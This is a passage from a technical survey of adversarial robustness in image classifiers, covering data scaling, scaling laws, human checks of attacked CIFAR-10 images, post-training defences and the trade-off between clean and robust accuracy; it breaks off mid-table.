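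Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in a simple model of image data, robustness can require more training images than clean accuracy does, whatever learning method is used. One image can be enough for high clean accuracy, while the number needed for robustness at a fixed perturbation size ε grows roughly with the square root of d, the number of input dimensions. The model treats the two classes as clouds of random noise, which photographs are not, so the result does not predict how many images CIFAR-10 requires. But it fits the evidence from robust overfitting, where adding images was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping.

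### Pseudo-labelled photographs

Labelling photographs is expensive, but unlabelled ones are plentiful. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used them through pseudo-labelling, which has three steps:

1. Train a classifier in the standard way on the labelled images.
2. Use it to guess a label for each unlabelled photograph.
3. Adversarially train a new network on both sets, treating the guesses as correct labels.

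The method works because the second step needs only clean accuracy, which takes fewer labelled images than robustness does. In the example above, the classifier trained on one image could label 100 more with almost no mistakes, and averaging those 100 would give a robust classifier. Carmon and colleagues proved a version of this for Schmidt's model.

For CIFAR-10, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used 500,000 unlabelled photographs selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Its WideResNet-28-10 has 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench, 6.5 points more than the larger WideResNet-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also used unlabelled images and reached 56.03% with a WideResNet-28-10.

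### Larger networks and better-tuned training

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal and colleagues kept the idea of extra photographs and tuned nearly everything else. They used wider and deeper networks, averaged the weights during training, and replaced ReLU with a smoother function called SiLU. Their results on RobustBench, next to the one by Carmon and colleagues, show roughly how much each change contributed:

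| Training | Network | Extra photographs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 89.48% | 62.76% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-34-20 | No | 85.64% | 56.82% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | No | 85.29% | 57.14% |

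With the architecture fixed, better-tuned training raises robust accuracy by 3.2 points, and moving to the larger network adds another 3.1. The extra photographs contribute the most. Training WideResNet-70-16 without them lowers robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.8 points. Without the photographs, going from WideResNet-34-20 to WideResNet-70-16 adds only 0.3 points of robust accuracy. This increase in network size is smaller than the one in the upper rows, but the result suggests that a very large network is of limited use with only 50,000 images.

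### Images from generative models

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a realistic image by removing the noise in many small steps. Once trained on CIFAR-10, it can generate any number of new images. Some models generate images of a requested class. For the others, a standard classifier labels the images, as in pseudo-labelling.

In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 64.20% robust accuracy by training on generated images, without any outside photographs. Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, slightly above the 65.87% that Gowal's team had achieved a year earlier with outside photographs. Generated images help even though the generator had seen only the same 50,000 training images, because a large network can memorise those images and the attacks on them but not an endless supply of variations.

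The generator's quality also matters. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) and raised the record to 70.69%. Later that year, Peng and colleagues reached 71.07% by modifying the WideResNet architecture.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

By then each record used more computation than the last, and it was unclear how far this could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, addressed the question with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts the result of larger ones. They varied three quantities:

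- The number of weights, N. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights.
- The number of training images, D. This ranged from 5 million to 100 million generated images, and the network saw each image essentially once.
- The quality of the images. They used seven generator settings and measured each with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. An FID of 0 means that the statistics match. The settings ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

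The team trained all the networks with TRADES at β = 5, using ten PGD steps. To save time, they measured robustness with 40 PGD steps on the Carlini-Wagner loss, which usually gives an accuracy about 1 point higher than AutoAttack.

They then fitted the following formula to the TRADES loss on attacked test images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Image quality affects the last two terms:

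E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

The other fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Poorer images raise the floor, E′, and lower B′, so adding more of them helps less. For the largest of the eight networks, with 100 million images from the best generator, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. The last term is the floor, and it makes up more than three-quarters of the loss.

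Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula's main constants to 40 runs with the best generator, and its two quality exponents to runs with three others. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit, which is good evidence for it within the range tested. It failed for the poorest images, so they fitted a second, more complicated formula in which low quality limits the benefit of extra images sooner. A third method traced the lowest loss reached at each level of computation. All three methods led to similar recommendations.

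### The compute-efficient choice

A trainer with a fixed budget can spend it on a larger network or on more images. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. One reason the number is so large is that each step of this kind of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Minimising L under this constraint gives

N ∝ FLOPs^0.48 and D ∝ FLOPs^0.52.

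With four times the computation, a trainer should therefore roughly double both the size of the network and the number of images. If the images are poor, more of the added computation should go to the network. In the third method, the exponent for network size was 0.73 with the poorest generator and 0.56 with one of the best.

By this standard, Wang and colleagues had trained too large a network on too few images. To test the prediction, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights, using the same training budget as Wang's WideResNet-70-16, which had 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point higher, and takes less than a third as much compute to run. The fit had excluded networks under 100 million weights trained on more than 10 million high-quality images, which made this a stricter test than it looks.

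A WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million weights then set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% clean accuracy. It was trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. Most of the team's final runs mixed in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones, but this was not essential, since a network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%.

According to the formula, training a network of half the optimal size takes only about 10% more computation, if the number of images grows to compensate. Anyone who expects to run the network many times would probably accept that increase to get a smaller network.

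### The predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues converted the loss into accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own networks:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

With perfect images, an infinite network and infinite data, the loss would be 0.48 and robust accuracy about 90%. With images from the best available generator, the loss would fall no lower than 0.56 and robust accuracy would level off at about 84%.

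Progress towards these limits would be very slow. With one of the best generators and 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the computation used for the 73.71% network, the formula predicts a loss of 0.61, or an accuracy of about 80%. Reaching the human level of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect images. The team estimates that this would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

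The plateau is less certain than the predictions near the data. The more complicated formula gives a minimum loss of 0.52 with perfect images, which the same line converts to 87% robust accuracy. Both figures lie far outside the range of the experiments, where the lowest losses were around 0.7. The formula describes WideResNets trained with TRADES, so a better architecture or training method could have a different limit. The conclusion that computation alone won't close the gap is safer, since the loss falls about equally slowly in both formulas.

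### Adversarial images that no longer show their original class

A floor above zero could be an artefact of the formula, or some attacked images could be impossible to classify correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people sorted the attacked versions into the ten classes and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also classified the attacked versions.

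On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25% less than for the originals. GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If the people would also have correctly classified the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants named its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants saw the same wrong class as the network. For example, one picture of a horse had come to look like a dog. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

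Changes within the L-infinity limit of 8/255 can therefore make a CIFAR-10 image's original label wrong, although the benchmark is scored as if they could not. To score 100%, a network would have to answer "horse" for a picture that people see as a dog. If 727 of the 10,000 test images are invalid, a more sensible maximum for this network's attacked images is about 93%, slightly above the average person's score.

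Most of the network's failures are still real errors, since people could recognise 72% of the images it missed. Removing the invalid images raised the network's accuracy only from 73.71% to 79.49%, compared with 96.46% for the average person.

The exact numbers call for some caution because all three people belonged to the research team. Their accuracy on the unaltered versions was also below 90%, so some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46% is an estimate of the share of images that remain recognisable, not of how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them.

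Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, but they looked for them only among the network's mistakes, so removing them could only raise its score. AutoAttack would also produce different images for a different network, and someone would have to inspect those too. Attacks that keep the original class visible would be a better solution, but nobody can yet write that condition as simply as a norm.

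The problem may affect training too. The ten-step PGD attack used in training turned the same horse into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training then teaches the network to label this image a horse. The team shows only this one example, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### MeanSparse

The current record comes from changing a network after its training. MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues (2024), adds a simple operation next to the activation functions inside an adversarially trained network. For each channel, it first measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that pass through. It then applies this rule to each value a:

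a becomes μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and otherwise stays the same.

If a channel has a mean of 2.0 and the threshold α · σ is 0.1, a value of 2.08 becomes 2.0, while 2.3 does not change. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can combine many of them into a large effect. Removing them should therefore weaken the attack more than it lowers clean accuracy. A larger α removes more of the attack but eventually also removes useful information.

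Amini and colleagues first used MeanSparse to raise the 71.07% record to 72.08%. According to Bunzel, MeanSparse reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy on a WideResNet-94-16, the architecture of the 73.71% network. This is a gain of 1.6 points in robust accuracy over that network, with almost no loss of clean accuracy and no further training.

The gain needs further testing because the operation could also mask gradients: its output is constant within the threshold, so the gradient there is zero. AutoAttack may then overestimate robustness, as it did for the k-winners network. An adaptive attack could use BPDA and ignore the operation when computing the gradient. A simpler test would attack the original network and transfer the images to the modified one. If either attack brought accuracy back down to about 73.7%, the improvement would not be real.

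For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack's scores have changed little under newer attacks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 leading RobustBench networks across three datasets. Instead of the usual loss, its attack maximises the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the correct class. The accuracy of one WideResNet-70-16 fell only from 70.70% to 70.56%, so the progress up to that level is very unlikely to be an artefact of weak testing. This is weaker evidence about MeanSparse, because its flat regions need an attack designed for them.

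Progress on the leaderboard has slowed. When Bunzel surveyed it, its 98 robust networks for CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255 dated from 2018 to 2024. The oscillator network by Habibi and colleagues does not reverse the slowdown, because a transfer attack brought its accuracy well below the record.

### L2 robustness on CIFAR-10

The same methods raised robust accuracy at the L2 limit of 0.5. In late 2020, RobustBench listed the *robustness* library's ResNet-50 at 69.24% and a WideResNet-34-10 trained with adversarial weight perturbation at 73.66%. The WideResNet-70-16 by Gowal and colleagues reached 74.50% without extra photographs and 80.53% with them. The extra photographs added 6.0 points, compared with 8.7 under L-infinity.

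The top entry in Bunzel's survey has 87.28% robust accuracy and 95.51% clean accuracy. Attacks within this limit lower the best network's accuracy by only about 8 points, compared with 18 for the best L-infinity network. The difference is mainly due to the smaller limit. The human test and the plateau of about 90% both apply to L-infinity 8/255, so they do not set a ceiling for L2 0.5. Far fewer attacked images should lose their original class at the smaller limit, but a similar test would have to confirm this.

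### ImageNet

On ImageNet at L-infinity 4/255, architectural changes played a larger part in the progress. The *robustness* library's ResNet-50 has 29.8% robust accuracy in Croce and Hein's tests. The leading networks, from two newer architecture families, reach almost 60%.

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, such as larger filters and fewer activation functions. Singh, Croce and Hein adapted it for adversarial training in 2023. They replaced its first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with several ordinary convolutions. They also started from a network that already had standard training and used heavy data augmentation. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that their large version, ConvNeXt-L, has 77.02% clean accuracy and 57.96% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Under the paper's own attack, which chooses its target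 classes differently, robust accuracy was only 0.02 points lower, and the attack took about a fifth of AutoAttack's time.

Swin-L is a large transformer that relates each image patch to others within a small window and shifts the windows between layers. An adversarially trained Swin-L reached 59.56% robust accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection. Like the extra photographs used for CIFAR-10, pretraining gives the network more images to learn from, but it does so before adversarial training begins.

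Neither result shows that the architecture itself caused the improvement. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L each have almost 200 million weights, about eight times as many as a ResNet-50, and their training recipes differ as well. In the earlier comparison, a small transformer and a ResNet-50 from the same study had almost the same L-infinity accuracy. Size, recipe and pretraining probably explain much of the improvement. The gap of about 2 points between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L is too small to show that transformers are better.

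MeanSparse initially raised the ImageNet record for robust accuracy only from 59.56% to 59.64%, a difference of four images out of the 5,000 that RobustBench uses for testing. The 30 ImageNet networks that Bunzel surveyed average 46.69%, well below the leaders.

The standard test images may also be too narrow a measure of robustness. Xie and colleagues built a test set of a million images from a collection of captioned web pictures, and found that the robustness of ImageNet networks differed considerably between this set and the usual one. Scaling laws like those for CIFAR-10 would show whether ImageNet accuracy is also approaching a plateau, but Bartoldson and colleagues leave that question to future work, along with measuring the share of invalid ImageNet images.

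## What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. Papers on robust classifiers rarely report the accuracy of a similar network with standard training, so readers cannot tell how much robust training reduced accuracy. Bunzel's survey, *VanillaBench*, provides this comparison. Robust networks are almost always less accurate, and researchers disagree about whether better training could remove the loss.

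### Robust networks compared with standard ones

Bunzel collected the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from four RobustBench rankings and compared each with several reference points. Some come from Papers with Code, a public collection of leaderboards: the best standard network, the median, and the median of the top ten. Another is the best standard network published by the same year as the robust one. The last is a standard network with the same architecture. The table gives the mean loss in percentage points, with the number of direct architecture matches in brackets:

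| Ranking | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against best | Loss against same architecture | Direct matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30) |

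Comparing robust classifiers with the best standard networks overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best standard networks also have newer architectures and more pretraining. Comparing networks from the same year hardly changes the result, since standard networks had already reached 99.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2019. Comparing networks with the same architecture gives a closer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

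Of the 184 architecture matches, 94 are proxies. For example, Bunzel found no published accuracy for a standard WideResNet-70-16, so he used the 95.34% that a WideResNet-40-8 reaches on CIFAR-10. He seems to have used the same figure for CIFAR-100 by mistake. The top CIFAR-100 network has 75.13% clean accuracy, and he puts it 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The mean loss of 17.47 points is therefore too high, and the 13.96 points from the ten direct matches is a safer figure.

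Other choices probably make the losses look too small. Many of the robust networks trained on extra photographs or generated images, which would also have helped the standard networks. On ImageNet, Bunzel used baselines from an older training recipe for common architectures, although better weights were available. MadryLab's networks, which share one recipe, give a cleaner comparison. Adversarial training lowered their ordinary accuracy by 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255, 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 at L2 0.5, and 13.7 points on ImageNet at L-infinity 4/255. The CIFAR-10 figures agree well with Bunzel's, but the ImageNet figure is much higher.

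The survey's tables are more reliable than its captions. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, which is impossible if the mean is 87.49%.

The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, mean clean accuracy rose from 62.56% for robust networks published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The ten CIFAR-10 networks most robust to L-infinity attacks average 93.65% clean accuracy, about six points above the average for the whole group.

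All these figures are averages over classes, so they can hide a large loss in one class. A 7.6-point loss on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, could mean a loss of about that much in every class, or 76 points in one class and none in the others. The survey does not report losses by class, so it does not show how evenly the losses are spread across classes.

### An argument that the loss is unavoidable

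Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. It has two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each example has two kinds of features:

- One strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

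A single weak feature is almost useless, but their average is very reliable. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, which changes the mean to −0.03y and makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 barely affects it.

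Tsipras and colleagues proved that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − e has a robust accuracy of at most

p / (1 − p) · e.

If p = 0.95 and e = 0.01, the limit is 19 × 0.01, or 19%. This is because the strong feature points to the wrong class in 5 of every 100 examples, while the weak features point to the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes one error per 100, so it must follow the weak features in at least four of those five.

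Now the attacker flips the weak features of the other 95 examples. These examples then look just like the five conflicting ones, except that their weak features are wrong. The classifier follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, so it gets at most 19 of the 95 right. It also fails on the original five, because flipping their weak features makes all their features point to the wrong class.

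The limit on accuracy under attack rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. More training data would not raise the limit, because it applies to every possible classifier.

Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the class, while adversarial training gave them none. Under standard training, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell as the researchers let the classifier use progressively weaker pixels. So the mechanism exists in real images, but the experiment does not show how much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet it explains.

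### Are real image classes far enough apart?

In the artificial task, the attacker can make an example of one class look like an example of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether this is possible in real datasets. For each image, they found the nearest training image of a different class, measured in L-infinity:

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Twice the attack limit ε |
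|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Restricted ImageNet uses only some of ImageNet's classes. Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicate or very noisy images from it and from SVHN. Their perturbation limits of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet are smaller than the customary 0.3 and 4/255, but the distances between classes are also more than twice the customary limits.

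If every two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and withstand every attack smaller than r. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. After an attack smaller than r, the image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier gives the same answer. On CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on attack size.

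Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They pointed out that the classes in the artificial task overlap, so the theorem does not apply to data whose classes are separated.

This reply is weaker than the table suggests. Two similar pictures can be far apart in L-infinity because of one very different pixel value. The proof also requires the distance to every possible image of a class, but a dataset contains only a sample of them. Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked CIFAR-10 images that people no longer assigned to their original class, such as the horse that had come to look like a dog. If that picture counts as a dog, the classes are not separated at 8/255. But such pictures may be too rare among ordinary photographs to affect clean accuracy.

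Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this objection with a family of artificial tasks. Each task has a perfectly robust classifier, and a learning algorithm can always find a classifier with perfect clean accuracy, but this does not guarantee that an algorithm can learn a robust one from data. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) questions whether classes are separated in the first place, arguing that overlap between them limits certified robustness.

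Yang and colleagues also measured where the accuracy is lost. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 0.031, with robust accuracy under ten-step PGD:

| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| PGD training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 98.93% | 84.46% | 48.58% |

PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 10.3 points on test images but by only 0.16 points on training images, where the network also has about 93% robust accuracy. So the network can be accurate and robust on the same images, and the drop in accuracy appears on new ones. This fits the view that the problem lies in training, but it does not refute Tsipras and colleagues, since a large network could also memorise a finite sample from their artificial task.

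Stronger evidence comes from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce memorisation. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES with β = 3 cut the loss of clean accuracy from 4.0 to 2.6 points and raised robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, so at least part of the original loss was avoidable. But on CIFAR-10, dropout reduced the loss only from 8.3 to 7.4 points.

### Too little data

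In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model less accurate, even when a perfect model exists. Suppose the correct output always equals the first of three inputs, so the true weights are (1, 0, 0). Among the weights that fit its data, the learner picks those with the smallest L2 norm.

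When the true weights are (1, 0, 0), a linear model that picks the smallest weights fitting its data learns (0, 0, 0) from the single example (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 0. Adding the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is 1, changes the learned weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was right, is now wrong. If the average squared value of the second input is ten times that of the first, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 (in units of the first input's average squared value). With enough varied examples, only the true weights would fit, and the error would disappear.

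Adversarial training also adds altered examples with correct labels, so it could harm clean accuracy in the same way. If so, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity attacks. Tsipras and colleagues found, most clearly on MNIST, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it only as they added more. The two groups may have observed different stages of the same pattern. Raghunathan and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attackers, the loss first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing. For attackers strong enough to change the true class, the loss remains even with infinite data.

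The remedy that Raghunathan and colleagues studied is robust self-training, the pseudo-labelling method that Carmon and colleagues had used to raise robust accuracy. For linear regression without noise, they proved that this removes the trade-off. They then tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs:

| Training | Extra photographs | Clean | Robust, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
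| PGD training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard, with pseudo-labels | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD training, with pseudo-labels | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with pseudo-labels | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The photographs raised both clean and robust accuracy. Comparing the 91.8% with the original 95.2% would exaggerate the benefit, because the photographs also improve standard training. PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the photographs and by 4.6 points with them.

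Lack of data probably explains a large part of the accuracy loss. In one of the largest CIFAR-10 runs, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a robust network on 500 million images. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, about 2 points below that of standard WideResNets trained on the original images. In Bunzel's direct matches, robust networks lose more clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. It is unclear whether lack of data explains the whole loss, because nobody can train on infinite data and a standard network given the same 500 million images might also improve.

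### A different definition of robust error

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attribute the loss of ordinary accuracy to the training objective. Adversarial training pushes the network to give the same class probabilities everywhere in the ball around an image, even though the true probabilities may vary there. Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.9, and a slightly blurrier version in the same ball is a cat with probability 0.7. A network that gives exactly these probabilities is perfectly accurate, but the usual objective penalises it for the difference, by about 0.12 if measured by KL divergence.

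Pang and colleagues propose an error measure called SCORE (self-consistent robust error), which compares the network's output at each altered image with the true probabilities at that same image. Under this measure, the perfectly accurate network in the example has zero error, so the most robust network is also the most accurate.

The true probabilities are unknown for real images, so nobody can train on SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues proved that for any proper distance between probability distributions, SCORE is at most the usual robust error plus a constant that does not depend on the network. KL divergence is not a proper distance because it is not symmetric, so they replaced it with the squared difference between the probabilities, which their theory also covers.

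They tested the change with TRADES and a million generated images. The first row for each dataset is earlier work with KL divergence:

| Dataset, network | Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | KL divergence | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Squared difference, β = 3 | 88.61% | 61.04% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | KL divergence | 60.46% | 33.49% |
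| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | Squared difference, β = 3 | 65.56% | 33.05% |

Clean accuracy rose by 2.6 and 5.1 points with little change in robust accuracy. Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 depends on β, which sets how heavily TRADES weights consistency relative to clean accuracy. With the squared difference and β = 6, the same network had only 86.64% clean accuracy.

The new definition does not change how robust accuracy is measured, because Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable class stays the same throughout the ball, even if its probability varies. Their best clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is still about 15 points below the 80.75% of a standard WideResNet-28-10. They accept that a trade-off remains in practice and attribute it to limited data.

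### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

A user who needs both kinds of accuracy now can combine two existing networks. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the class probabilities of a standard classifier, g, and a robust one, h:

mixed output = (1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x), with α between 0.5 and 1.

Mixing the two classifiers' probabilities works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose the robust classifier has weight α = 0.6, and the standard classifier always gives its predicted class a probability of 1. On a clean picture of a dog, the robust classifier wrongly gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.40, while the standard one correctly predicts "dog". The mixture gives "dog" 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 and "cat" 0.27, so its prediction is correct. On an attacked picture of a dog, the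 standard classifier predicts "cat", but the robust one gives "dog" 0.85 and "cat" 0.05. The mixture gives "dog" 0.51 and "cat" 0.43, so its prediction is still correct.

MixedNUTS widens this difference in confidence. It standardises the robust network's scores, pushes low ones towards zero, and raises the rest to a power, which makes confident answers more confident and uncertain ones less so. The adjustment has three parameters. Given a small set of images that have already been attacked, a laptop can search for good values of these and α in under ten seconds. Neither network needs further training, but the user has to run both.

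On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy. Compared with the best robust network that Bai and colleagues considered, it gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. Its clean and robust accuracies are 95.19% and 69.71% on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% and 58.50% on ImageNet. Bunzel reports that MixedNUTS loses the least clean accuracy relative to the best standard CIFAR-10 network, 4.27 points. But that loss corresponds to a clean accuracy of 95.23%, which Bai and colleagues list for an earlier mixed classifier.

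The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, including mixtures, so mixing could not avoid the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy on their artificial task. But if the robust accuracies of MixedNUTS are right, much of the loss of ordinary accuracy in single robust networks on CIFAR-100 was avoidable.

MixedNUTS makes the standard classifier give all its probability to one class, which masks the gradients in that half of the mixture. Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to get around this, so the robust accuracies they report are only as reliable as that adaptation. AutoAttack has failed on at least one other RobustBench entry, for which a transfer attack gave the lowest known robust accuracy, according to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024).

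A tester can avoid the problem by attacking only the robust half. The standard classifier can add at most 1 − α to a wrong class. If the robust classifier's lead for the right class stays above (1 − α)/α (0.67 when α = 0.6) everywhere in the ball, the mixture's answer cannot change. Bai and colleagues use this condition to choose their parameters. A tester can estimate robust accuracy by counting the test images that still meet the condition under a strong attack, on the assumption that the standard half always fails. The robust half has ordinary gradients, so this estimate would be about as reliable as AutoAttack's result for any adversarially trained network.

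## What robust classifiers learn, and how far it matches human vision

Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial task to explain the loss of ordinary accuracy. In this task, a robust classifier has to give up thousands of features that are individually weak but very reliable together. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real photographs also contain such features, and that ordinary networks are easy to fool because they use them. If this is right, adversarial training changes which patterns in an image affect a network's answer.

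### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. It could be the value of one pixel or a measure of how furry an animal is. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. For two classes, y = 1 and y = −1:

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label.
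- A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes y · f(x + δ) as low as the limit on δ allows.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push that average below zero, which turns the feature into evidence for the wrong class.

In the artificial task from the previous section, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, so its average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An L-infinity change of 0.06 lowers this only to 0.84. The scaled mean of the 10,000 weak features has an average of 0.95, which makes it slightly more useful, but the same attack lowers it to −0.95.

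Standard training teaches a network to use both robust and non-robust features because both lower the loss. This would also explain why an attack made for one network can also fool another, since two networks trained on similar images are likely to learn the same non-robust features.

### Training on images rebuilt from a robust network

To test the account, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They started with a ResNet-50 trained against L2 changes of up to 0.5, and used its representation of each image, g(x), which is the list of values in the last layer before the class scores. They then built a new training set:

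1. Take a training image x with label y, and compute g(x).
2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Change this second image by gradient descent to minimise ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂, where z is the image being changed.
4. Add the result to the new set with the label y.

The random starting image carries no information about y. Features that the robust network doesn't use should therefore be useless in the new set, provided that gradient descent leaves them roughly as they were. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network. They also tried starting from random noise. These are the accuracies on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images:

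| Training set | Training | Clean | L2 0.25 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
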